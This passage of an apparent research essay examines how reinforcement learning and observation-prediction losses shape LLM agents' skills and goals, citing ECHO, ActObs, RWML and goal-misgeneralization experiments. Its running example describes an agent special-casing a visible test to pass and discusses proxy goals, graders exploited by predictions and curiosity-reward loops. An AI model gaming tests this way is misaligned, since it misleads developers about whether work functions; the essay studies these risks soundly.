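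If all sixteen attempts fail, the mean reward is 0, so every rᵢ − μ is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations typically add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the agent learns nothing from the reward, even if the sixteen logs contain hundreds of informative error messages. The advantages are also all 0 if all sixteen attempts succeed.

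Groups in which all sixteen attempts fail are fairly common on hard tasks. If each attempt independently has a 12.5 per cent chance of success, all sixteen fail about 12 per cent of the time (0.875¹⁶ ≈ 0.12). With a 5 per cent chance, all sixteen fail about 44 per cent of the time.

### How much information the reward carries

Information theory puts a number on the difference between the two signals. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A result that is easier to guess carries less, so a reward that equals 1 in only 12.5 per cent of attempts carries on average

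−0.125 log₂ 0.125 − 0.875 log₂ 0.875 ≈ 0.54 bits

Suppose that each attempt also contains 5,000 observation tokens, and that the network's average surprise at each is 0.3 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Together they carry

5,000 × 0.3 × 1.44 ≈ 2,160 bits

or about 4,000 times as much as the reward. This is an illustration, not a measurement of any one training run. The 0.3 is realistic, since Shrivastava and colleagues measured between 0.24 and 0.46 for their two Qwen3 models before reinforcement learning, using logs from a larger model. The 5,000 is just a round number. The total also overstates what a network could usefully learn, because some of the surprise comes from things like timestamps and process numbers, which more training would not make predictable.

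Similar estimates appear in discussions of how efficiently reinforcement learning uses computing power. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines, argues that a policy-gradient method such as GRPO gets a roughly fixed number of bits from each episode, however long it is, whereas supervised learning gets an amount that grows with the number of tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord develops the comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that each token offers a model about 3 bits late in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. A pass-or-fail task offers at most one bit after 10,000 tokens or, for the longest tasks, more than a million. It offers the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time.

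These limits apply to what the reward can reveal about the goal the developers intended. If G is that goal and the training algorithm already has the trajectory τ, then the reward r can on average reduce the uncertainty about G by no more than its own information content:

I(G; r | τ) ≤ H(r) ≈ 0.54 bits

where I is the reduction in uncertainty and H(r) is the information in the reward. The sixteen attempts in a group carry at most 16 × 0.54 ≈ 8.7 bits. The 2,160 bits in the observations are mostly about Python, the file system and the billing library. As with the exploration records in Jin and colleagues' theorem, they may contain no information about G unless some of the text is about what the developers want or how they score the work.

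Still, half a bit per episode adds up. Thinking Machines give the example of about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which would supply 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. They also count 5.3 million episodes in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. A 25-token sentence stating a goal would take only about 75 bits at Ord's 3 bits per token. A long training run could therefore supply enough information to specify a goal many times over.

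The more serious problem is still that some goals earn the same reward in every training episode. Even five million such episodes contain no information about which of those goals the developers intended. Longer training helps choose between them only if some of the additional episodes reward them differently.

### Few bits can still change a network a lot

Half a bit of information from the reward can still move the weights by a large amount. In the update formula, the reward supplies a single number for each attempt, and the tokens supply a direction that can involve every weight in the network. The size of the step depends on the learning rate and the advantages. If only 1 of the 16 attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87 instead of +2.65, so a rarer success produces a larger update per token.

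Small changes to the weights can also produce large changes in behaviour. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 and trained just 13 additional numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. Training them with GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83 per cent. The size of the GSM8K gain depends on the baseline, since a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2 per cent. But that table also shows a large gain in the average over six mathematics benchmarks, from 40.3 to 50.1.

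Morris and colleagues give an explanation of the result that largely matches the table of behaviours. Most of what varies between attempts is noise, and the useful information is in the reward, which provides at most k · H(R) bits for k attempts at one problem. Over many samples, features that correlate with reward add up, while the others cancel. Supervised training has no reward to separate useful features from noise, so the network also has to store irrelevant details of each solution. However, their problems involved no tools, so the attempts contained no observations from an environment.

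In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord and others, Beren Millidge asks how reinforcement learning can often produce strong gains within as few as ten training steps if it receives so little information. He suggests, in what he calls a speculative explanation, that the few bits it receives are all about success at the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction are not. A language model already has most of the necessary skills, so it may need only a small and very precise adjustment.

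This is a good answer to the claim that reinforcement learning must be weak, but it does not show that the reward identifies the intended goal. Millidge explicitly sets that problem aside by assuming a perfectly specified reward. In the billing example, the bit from the hidden tests records only whether they passed. An agent that learns from it very efficiently will get very good at passing the tests, whatever its reason for passing them.

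Ord had already partly anticipated Millidge's objection. He writes that his figures are upper limits, that some information is worth more than other information, and that his argument may therefore carry less weight than it first seems. Both expect reinforcement learning to improve performance on the rewarded tasks more than other abilities. For the question of goals, this agreement matters more than their dispute about efficiency. If the reward supplies a small, narrow correction to a network that has already learned a great deal, then the earlier training probably strongly influences which of the equally rewarded goals the network ends up with. None of these experiments measured goals, though, so this is an inference from results about skills.

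### Observations that acquire value

In some older algorithms, observations also affect training through a learned estimate of reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for example, trains a *critic* alongside the policy. The critic learns a value function V, which estimates the final reward the agent can expect given the trajectory so far. An observation that reliably comes before success, such as "12 passed", then raises V as soon as it appears, many turns before the agent receives the reward.

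Suppose the critic currently gives these estimates for the billing attempt:

| Turn | Observation | V after the observation | Change in V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | File saved | 0.45 | – |
| 8 | `NameError` | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| 9 | File saved | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| 10 | 12 passed | 0.80 | +0.40 |

The critic can learn from these changes with a *temporal-difference update*, which moves an earlier estimate towards a later, better informed one. If τ₉ is the trajectory up to the end of turn 9, the error in its estimate is

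δ₁₀ = r₁₀ + γV(τ₁₀) − V(τ₉) = 0 + 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40

The immediate reward r₁₀ is 0, because the hidden tests have not run yet. The discount factor γ, which can make later rewards count for less, is 1 here. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is

V(τ₉) ← 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.44

The critic's estimate for a trajectory like τ₉ is now slightly higher, even though this update used no reward. The 0.80 originally came from rewards. If four out of five earlier trajectories with "12 passed" at this point went on to pass the hidden tests, repeated updates would bring the estimate close to 0.80.

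PPO uses the same errors to train the policy. In the simplest version, the command at turn 10 gets an advantage of +0.40. In practice, developers usually pass part of each error back to earlier actions, so the repair at turn 9 would also get some credit. If each turn counts as one step and the share is multiplied by 0.95 per step, the repair gets 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.43 from these two turns. The fall at turn 8 counts against the faulty edit at turn 7, though the later gains may outweigh it. Unlike GRPO, PPO can therefore use a traceback to assign different advantages to actions in the same attempt.

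This gives observations more influence, but it does not create a new source of information about the developers' goal. If γ is 1 and the value after the end of the episode is 0, then the errors over a whole episode add up to

Σₜ δₜ = R − V(τ₀)

where R is the final reward and V(τ₀) is the estimate at the start. Every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The high value of "12 passed" moves credit from one turn to another without adding to the total.

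The critic's mistakes can still push the policy in the wrong direction. For example, the agent might write a special case for the visible test, and the critic might again raise its estimate from 0.40 to 0.80 when "12 passed" appears. If the hidden tests then fail, the final error is −0.80. If PPO passes no errors back, the command that displayed "12 passed" keeps its advantage of +0.40, and only the final action gets a negative advantage. If PPO passes all the errors back, that command's advantage is the actual result minus the earlier estimate, 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. Because the trajectory includes the special case, the critic may eventually learn to give it a low value. Until then, passing the visible tests can act as a substitute reward, and the policy could learn it as a proxy.

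The critic is used for training, and the policy can run without it afterwards, so a high value in the critic is not yet a goal of the agent. Under Schroeder's theory, desires are representations that drive reward-based learning, so the critic's response to "12 passed" would come closer to counting as a desire. On the action-based view, that response matters only if the trained policy goes on to try to pass visible tests, even when passing them no longer leads to reward.

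According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, GRPO replaces the critic with the average score of the group. The message "12 passed" therefore has no value of its own in the GRPO update, and attempts that displayed it gain an advantage only if they also do better on the hidden tests. The policy may still treat the message as good news, because it was trained on a great deal of text by programmers who were pleased to see their tests pass. GRPO will leave that tendency in place as long as it does not lower the reward.

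## What changes when observations become training targets?

In 2026, several research groups changed the loss mask so that agents also learned to predict what their environment would return. Their experiments show how training an agent's weights directly on observations affects the agent.

### Predicting the terminal's replies

ECHO, the method of Shrivastava and colleagues, adds one term to the GRPO loss:

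L = L_GRPO + λ · L_env, where L_env = −(1/|O|) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x<ₜ)

The sum runs over the tokens that the terminal printed, and |O| is the number of observation tokens in the episode. The sum leaves out the standard warnings that follow a malformed command, because the network memorizes them within about 60 training steps. The weight λ was 0.05 in the main experiments. The extra term adds almost no computation, because the network already computes the token probabilities while processing the episode.

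In the billing example, suppose the network gave `NameError` a probability of 0.60 after the faulty edit at turn 7. Before each loss is divided by its token count, ECHO raises the raw score for that token by 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.02, whether the hidden tests later pass or fail. If all sixteen attempts fail, GRPO contributes nothing, and the whole update comes from predicting the terminal's output.

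Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 8,770 terminal tasks, with GRPO alone and with ECHO. They then tested the models on TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 hard command-line tasks, with five attempts at each task. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Starting model | Successes in 445 attempts, GRPO | Successes in 445 attempts, ECHO |
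| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 (2.70%) | 23 (5.17%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 (5.17%) | 48 (10.79%) |
| Qwen3-8B after imitating expert demonstrations | 34 (7.64%) | 35 (7.87%) |

Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The gain at 14 billion parameters is well above that, but the gain at 8 billion is only slightly larger. The smaller gain is more believable because the same model also improved on three other test sets, for instance from 54.9 to 63.7 per cent on held-out tasks of the kind it had trained on.

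ECHO did less well in an outside test. Zhang and colleagues applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to imitate expert trajectories. The model solved 9.6 per cent of TerminalBench-2.0 tasks on a single attempt, compared with 12.3 per cent with plain GRPO. They trained for 135 steps on different tasks, so this is not an exact replication, but the result fits the last row of the table, where ECHO barely improved the TerminalBench-2.0 score of a model with expert training.

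ECHO's effect on prediction is clearer. Shrivastava and colleagues had their models predict the terminal output in 2,168 episodes recorded from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so none of them could do well just by memorizing the results of its own usual actions. GRPO alone barely changed the prediction error. With ECHO, the 8-billion-parameter model's average error on familiar kinds of task fell from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct token from about 0.75 to 0.93. On two less familiar sets of tasks, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25.

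ECHO also partly replaced expert training. Starting from plain Qwen3-8B, it matched GRPO started from the expert-trained model on the two internal test sets and came close on a third, without the roughly 15,000 expert demonstrations. On TerminalBench-2.0 it closed only half the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that ECHO teaches how terminals respond, while demonstrations also teach strategy, such as how to divide up a task and when to stop. Strategy is also a skill, but it depends more on what the agent is trying to achieve, and predicting the terminal seems to have helped less with it.

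### Training on after the reward stops

Shrivastava and colleagues also took their strongest 8-billion-parameter ECHO model, removed the GRPO term and trained it for up to 100 more steps on prediction alone. The model still attempted tasks, but the updates did not depend on whether it succeeded.

| Tasks | Attempts used for training | Change in success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTerm, mostly writing Python scripts | Only those with valid commands throughout | +10.0 points |
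| Internal development set | Only those with valid commands throughout | +5.2 points |
| New tasks like those used in training | All | +3.8 points |
| TBLite, a set of harder terminal tasks | Only those with valid commands throughout | −3.9 points |

These are the best changes during the extra training, which makes the method look better. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of about 2.5 points for an average over 100 tasks, so the last two rows could partly be noise. The gain on PyTerm, from about 11 to 21 per cent, is too large for noise to explain. The researchers suspect that PyTerm benefits because its tracebacks and printed values often point directly to what the agent should change next. TBLite depends more on files, settings and running processes that the terminal does not display.

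These updates used no reward, so the gains are easier to explain as better pursuit of an existing aim than as a new aim. Before the updates, the model had already trained with reward for 500 steps and tended to try to complete tasks. In the billing example, better predictions of Python's behaviour would let the agent write `cents` at turn 7 and save two turns, whatever it wanted from the repair. We would expect such gains if observations mainly improve the world model.

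However, the developers still applied some of their own standards on the less familiar tasks, where they kept only attempts in which every command was valid. Without such a filter, Shrivastava and colleagues warn, the network can learn mainly to predict its own failures, such as malformed commands and unproductive loops. A human standard of orderly work therefore determined which parts of the environment the network learned about, even though the filter did not reward any action.

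### Predictability and surprise as objectives

Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of λ between 0.001 and 0.2 and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked best. Performance levelled off or fell at 0.1, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into episodes whose terminal output was easy to predict but no longer useful.

It is tempting to say that the agent in these runs had learned to want a predictable terminal, but the loss contains no direct incentive for that. Let C(τ) be the total surprise in an episode, the sum of −log p over its observation tokens. If training tried to reduce the average of C over all the episodes the agent might produce, the gradient would be

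∇E[C(τ)] = E[∇C(τ)] + E[C(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)]

where π(τ) is the probability of the agent's own actions in the episode. The term E[∇C(τ)] improves predictions and takes the actions as given. The other term changes the actions, and reducing surprise through it would steer the agent towards commands with dull output. ECHO uses only E[∇C(τ)].

The collapse must therefore have happened indirectly. Shrivastava and colleagues say the prediction objective competes with the policy update when λ is too large. A plausible explanation is that strong prediction updates distort the action probabilities, because predictions and action probabilities depend on the same weights. If the agent then drifts into repeating itself, its output becomes easy to predict and the prediction loss no longer changes much. GRPO could correct the drift, but not if every attempt in a group fails. None of this requires a learned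 goal, since the policy could simply be damaged.

Researchers have also put surprise into the reward itself. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration by Self-Supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) proposed a well-known version that rewards an agent for reaching situations whose results it predicts badly, to encourage exploration where other rewards are rare. The policy now follows the gradient E[C(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)] towards actions with surprising results, while a predictor learns from those results and gradually makes them less surprising.

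This works badly when some observations are random. An agent exploring a maze might find a television that shows static, fail to predict the next picture however long it watches, and keep collecting reward for staying there. Burda and colleagues discussed this in 2018 as the "noisy TV" problem. A terminal agent could do the same with one command:

`head -c 75 /dev/urandom | base64`

Each time it runs, the command prints 100 random characters worth 6 bits each, or 600 bits of surprise. 100 tokens of familiar output carry only about 10 bits for a model with the ECHO-trained error of 0.07 nats per token. An agent trained with a strong enough curiosity reward could learn to keep running this command instead of repairing the billing library.

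With a curiosity reward, observations determine which behaviour training reinforces, but only through a rule that the developers wrote. If the developers reversed the sign and rewarded predictable observations, the agent would learn to avoid the same television. Even a fixed rule would leave some doubt about the learned goal, since an agent that always found surprise in front of flickering screens might learn to look for flickering screens rather than surprise.

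### Observation training before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues introduced prediction earlier in training. Their method, ActObs, trains a model to imitate the actions in recorded expert trajectories and to predict the terminal output, with equal weight on every token. The comparison model learns only the expert's actions. Both then go through the same GRPO training with no prediction loss, so any later difference must come from the starting weights.

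During the imitation stage, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient from action tokens with the gradient from observation tokens on 256 held-out trajectories. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two gradients would change the weights in the same direction and 0 when the directions are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.83 at the start and fell to the level of noise within the first 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps.

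A small step of size η that reduces the action loss changes the observation loss by approximately

ΔL_obs ≈ −η · ‖g_act‖ · ‖g_obs‖ · c

where g_act and g_obs are the two gradients and c is their cosine similarity. At 0.83, learning to act like the expert also improves predictions of the terminal. Near 0, it has almost no immediate effect on them. Over the whole stage, training on actions alone left the model worse at predicting terminal output than the base model. The formula ignores effects that build up over many steps, and those may explain the decline, as may small negative similarities hidden in the noise.

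Near-perpendicular gradients are only weak evidence that a network keeps its goals and beliefs separate. The action gradient covers everything that goes into writing a command, from Python syntax to debugging habits, and only a small part of it, if any, concerns goals. Unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular by default. In the same experiment, training on observations changed how the agent later acted.

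The change appeared mainly after GRPO. The table shows the percentage of TerminalBench-2.0 tasks that the 8-billion-parameter models solved at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Trained on actions only, then GRPO | Trained on actions and observations, then GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| 8 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| 16 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

Observation training made a single attempt slightly less likely to succeed but increased the chance that at least one of several would. For example, if a policy solves one task 90 per cent of the time and never solves another, its average success rate is 45 per cent with one attempt at each task and about 50 per cent with sixteen. A policy that solves the same tasks 50 and 20 per cent of the time averages only 35 per cent with one attempt but about 99 per cent with sixteen.

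The differences at one and at sixteen attempts are both a little under two standard errors, which do not include variation between training runs. Raising the weight on observations strengthened the trade-off step by step, which is further evidence of the trade-off. At 4 billion parameters, the model with observation training did better at every number of attempts, so there was no trade-off. It also solved 13.9 per cent of code-editing tasks from outside its training on one attempt, against 9.7 per cent for the model without it.

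Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to exploration. After GRPO, the models with observation training behaved more like their starting weights and kept more variety in their action probabilities. Both models were about equally certain about the first few tokens, where the command is chosen, but the one with observation training was less certain about later tokens, where arguments, options and file paths usually appear. Raising the other model's sampling temperature until its variety matched did not narrow the gap at sixteen attempts, so randomness alone does not explain the advantage.

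Some controls narrow down the cause. A model trained on observations first and on actions afterwards received as much observation training but did not get the benefit, scoring 23.6 per cent at sixteen attempts. Pairing commands with output from other trajectories cut single-attempt success after the imitation stage from 7.9 to 3.7 per cent. Oddly, unrelated production logs left it at 7.9. Zhang and colleagues report the last two controls only before GRPO, so these results do not show whether the later change in exploration requires genuine output.

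Exploration could affect an agent's goals because GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that occurs in at least one attempt. If the billing agent has a 2 per cent chance per attempt of trying an amount other than 1000 cents, the behaviour has a 28 per cent chance of appearing in a group of sixteen attempts. At 10 per cent per attempt, the chance is 81 per cent. More varied arguments could therefore expose a special-case repair and allow training to select against it using the hidden tests. But Zhang and colleagues mostly measured variety in how an agent carries out a command it has already chosen.

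### Which observations are worth predicting

ECHO and ActObs train on nearly everything the terminal prints. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes effort on irrelevant text and can interfere with learning the task. The paper compares three methods on question answering with a search tool and on simulated online shopping: GRPO alone, GRPO with ECHO-style prediction of whole observations, and its own selective method.

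Training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whole observations lowered its average score on questions that need several documents from 18.88 to 17.71 per cent, while the selective method raised it to 22.06. With the 8-billion-parameter model, predicting whole observations raised the score from 35.79 to 38.15 per cent, and the selective method raised it to 40.48.

The small model's 1.17-point drop is less certain than it looks. The score weights four test sets equally, and one of them, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions. With whole-observation prediction, the model answered 19 of these correctly instead of 24, and those five questions account for 1.0 of the 1.17 points lost. Two of the other sets improved slightly. The fourth, with more than 12,000 questions, fell by 3.1 points, which is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The main results have no error bars,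 though, so this drop could still come from variation between training runs. Whole-observation prediction therefore sometimes does worse than plain reinforcement learning, but it is hard to say how often.

The selective method's test of relevance bears more directly on goals. The method splits an observation into sentences or parts of a web page. For each piece, it hides the rest of the observation and calculates the probability the network assigns to the agent's actual next response. The network learns to predict only the pieces that score well above the average for that observation. The method also gives less weight to text that the network already predicts with confidence.

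Text therefore counts as relevant when it relates to what the agent was already doing. Suppose the billing agent reads a log that contains both "12 passed" and a note about how customers' refunds should round. If its next step is to declare the task finished, "12 passed" makes that step more probable and the note probably does not, so training includes the test result and leaves out the note. An agent that cared about correct bills would have responded to the note and then learned more about rounding. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures correlation, not whether a piece of text influenced the decision. If the method works as intended, the agent's current aims help determine what it learns about the world, and the resulting world model may suit those aims better than others.

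Another approach ignores exact wording. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, in which the model reasons about an action and then writes the observation it expects. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to the real observation, as measured by a separate model that turns texts into vectors. This training raised success on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks, from 13.0 to 32.6 per cent without any reward for completing tasks. Token-by-token prediction on the same data lowered it to 2.8 per cent. A control that rewarded only correct formatting reached 15.1 per cent, so better formatting explains little of the gain.

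RWML also shows that the reward for prediction can itself be a proxy for accuracy. In a variant where a language model graded predictions from 0 to 1, ALFWorld success was only 3.6 per cent, and the grader sometimes gave high marks to answers that exploited its weaknesses. The environment always supplied the correct answer, but the reward depended on how the grader compared the prediction with it.

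*ENVRL* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) trained agents to predict the next observation and to infer which action had led from one observation to the next. Inferring actions encourages the network to focus on the parts of its surroundings that it can influence, which would help it ignore a television nobody controls. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the combination raised the success rate from 72.8 to 77.4 per cent on ALFWorld and from 56.8 to 67.0 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. As with ECHO, too much weight on prediction was harmful. Doubling the starting weights from 0.2 to 0.4 gave scores of 72.3 and 57.8 per cent, about the same as with no prediction. Performance also fell when the weights were not gradually reduced during training.

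### Feedback as a lesson in what to do

In all these methods, the network predicts or interprets the environment's text. Developers can also convert the text into targets for actions, which changes the agent's behavior more directly.

One way is self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own answers under better conditions. The same network acts as teacher and student, but the teacher also sees the feedback. Suppose that, before the edit at turn 7, the billing agent gives `total` a probability of 0.60 and `cents` 0.30. With the later traceback added to its input, the same network gives `total` 0.02 and `cents` 0.95. A simple version of the training loss is

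L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, f, y<ₜ) ‖ π(· | x, y<ₜ) )

Here x is the original input, f is the feedback, y is the agent's response, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities stay fixed during the update. The student's raw score for `cents` rises in proportion to 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, and its score for `total` falls in proportion to 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. After enough such updates, the agent avoids the mistake without seeing the traceback.

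*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Shrivastava and colleagues list it among the methods that supplement a single score with rich textual feedback. Such feedback is attractive because one error message can identify which token was wrong, whereas GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same advantage.

But the response to an error message comes from the network, not from the message. Nearly every competent network would react to an undefined variable in the same way, but reactions to the test output at turn 3, `assert 999 == 1000`, could vary more. One network might respond with a general repair, and another with a special case for 1000 cents. Self-distillation would train each network towards its own response, so the standard of improvement is whatever the model already applies when it reads feedback. This is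 useful if the model treats a failing test as a sign of a faulty function. If it treats the test as an obstacle, training strengthens that habit and makes it available even without the feedback. Developers can add a check, such as keeping only responses that pass the hidden tests, but then the hidden tests set the standard again.

Other methods use a judge, usually another language model. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a judge's critiques. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judge turns the environment's responses into scores for individual steps, or into hints used as distillation targets.

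Training on the judge's scores or hints shapes the agent's conduct, and could select against a goal that leads to conduct the judge dislikes. Training the network to predict the judge's critiques teaches it what the judge would say. This is almost purely modelling the objective, since a network can predict "this special case hides the real fault" very accurately whether or not its own goals count against hiding faults. Because the weights are shared, some of that knowledge may well improve the agent's behaviour, as seems to happen with terminal output. But better task scores can't show whether the agent has also acquired the judge's preferences.

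### Skill, exploration and goals

The gains in these studies are mostly in skill. Agents with observation training predicted their environments better, completed more tasks and often wasted less effort. With RWML, for example, the share of invalid or inefficient actions on ALFWorld fell from 59 to 39 per cent. ActObs also changed exploration by leaving the agent with more ways to carry out a command. Neither change shows which goal an agent has, because both would help the billing agent with any of the candidate goals.

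The main experiments in the five studies, *ECHO*, *Don't Mask the Environment*, *Model What Matters*, *ENVRL* and the paper on RWML, do not test which goal the agent pursues when a proxy and the intended goal favor different actions. Their benchmarks measure whether the agent passes unit tests, answers a question correctly, buys the right product or completes a household task. Some use unfamiliar tasks, but the criteria for success are much the same as in training. An agent that had learned to pass tests by any means would score at least as well on TerminalBench-2.0 as an equally skilled agent that aimed to produce working software.

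The results are still some evidence about goals, because they show that one can't infer how a loss will affect an agent just from what the loss measures. The prediction loss contains no preference among outcomes, but it changed which tasks agents solved, how varied their commands were and, at a high enough weight, whether they did anything useful. Since the same weights produce predictions and actions, it could also shift what an agent aims at. Terminal output contains little information about what an agent should want, so there is no particular reason to expect such a shift to favour the developers' goal. It might instead strengthen a proxy, for example if much of the network's training goes into predicting exactly when "12 passed" will appear.

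## Do richer observations leave fewer possible goals, or more?

Researchers can tell which goal an agent has learned only in situations where the candidate goals require different actions. The first controlled experiments to create such situations used small video games. They provide evidence that rich observations give an agent more things to pursue in place of the intended goal, but also that varied episodes can separate those things from the reward, so that training selects against pursuing them.

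### A coin in plain view

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied a great deal. A program generated 100,000 of them, and the agent trained for 200 million time steps.

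The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

The agent could see the coin throughout, since its input was the picture on the screen and every training level had a coin. However, no training level gave different rewards for going to the coin and going to the right-hand end. One could also describe the agent as wrong about what earns points, but a clear view of the coin did not help on either description.

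*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and added a test in which the coin was invisible. The agent scored almost the same as when it could see the coin, so it had apparently been collecting coins only by accident. In the original experiment, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they calculated an agent that completely ignored it would.

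When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both changes created levels where an agent that ignored the coin lost points, without giving the agent a better view.

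The CoinRun agents also trained with a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to move right, even though both had learned from the same images and rewards.

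### Corners, colours and keys

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent controlling a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also tried varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, well after location had become unreliable.

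In a second maze, the mouse earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places. In the test it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The rewards did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from an *inductive bias*, a tendency of the network and training algorithm to find one of two equally good solutions more easily.

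The third environment is closer to a long task because its proxy is a useful intermediate step. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, but is rewarded only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn as a goal because they turn up more often than rewards do. In the billing example, "12 passed" likewise turns up more often than the final score, which could make it easier to learn as a goal.

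To inform the agent about its inventory, the game also displayed the keys it had collected in the top right corner of the screen. This gave the agent another thing to pursue, and it occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the displayed keys.

### Longer episodes and ignored losses

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of episode length directly. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy one monster each. During the first 25 steps monsters are almost always around, so shields are worth having. Later the trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters, so only apples matter.

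When agents trained on 25-step episodes were tested on 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this. So longer episodes can rule out a wrong goal, at least when they last long enough for pursuing that goal to reduce reward.

Shah and colleagues point out that even the short episodes contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The agents got points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields also scored well over 25 steps, so training would have done little to change that preference.

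Their other main example came from an existing system that nobody had designed to show the problem. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, gaining points for correct visits and losing points for wrong ones. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and repeatedly lost points.

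This agent observed its past reward, so it could in principle have detected that it was losing points and started to explore instead. But partners in training always followed the right order, so no episode rewarded the agent for abandoning its partner. Its training also included a separate loss for predicting the partner's relative position, much like the prediction losses added to terminal agents. That loss may have made the partner easier to follow, though Shah and colleagues did not test this.

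### Why complex environments offer more proxies

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect this problem to get worse as the environment becomes more complex. One is that a complex environment contains more variables, so more of them could serve as a proxy for the training objective.

Another reason is that proxies save computation. An agent that cares only about the training objective has to work out what would promote it in each situation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realise that the injury might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain needs no such calculation. Training could likewise build in proxies that usually promote the objective, leaving the agent more computation for planning. The saving is larger in a complex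 environment, and it may be worthwhile even if the proxy is imperfect.

Proxies that appear directly in the input are also simple to represent. Early humans could sense food and pain but could not observe DNA. In the billing example, the agent can see "12 passed", the absence of a traceback and the number of lines it has changed, but it never sees the hidden tests. If training favours compact solutions, a goal that refers to something on the screen has an advantage over one that refers to something the agent must infer.

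More observations do not necessarily help to separate these goals, even when they show what the reward depends on. Hubinger and colleagues describe an environment where the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, which lights it ten seconds later. The reward arrives with the light rather than the press, so its timing shows that it depends on the lamp. Yet an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the light both press as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

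### Counting the surviving proxies

The case for optimism is that variety can eliminate proxies very quickly. Suppose an agent can observe F features, each of which would make a possible goal. In any given episode, each feature matches the reward with probability q, so an agent pursuing it would score as well as one pursuing the intended goal. If episodes are independent, the expected number of features that match in all of N episodes is

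F · q^N

| Features (F) | Chance of a match per episode (q) | Episodes (N) | Expected survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
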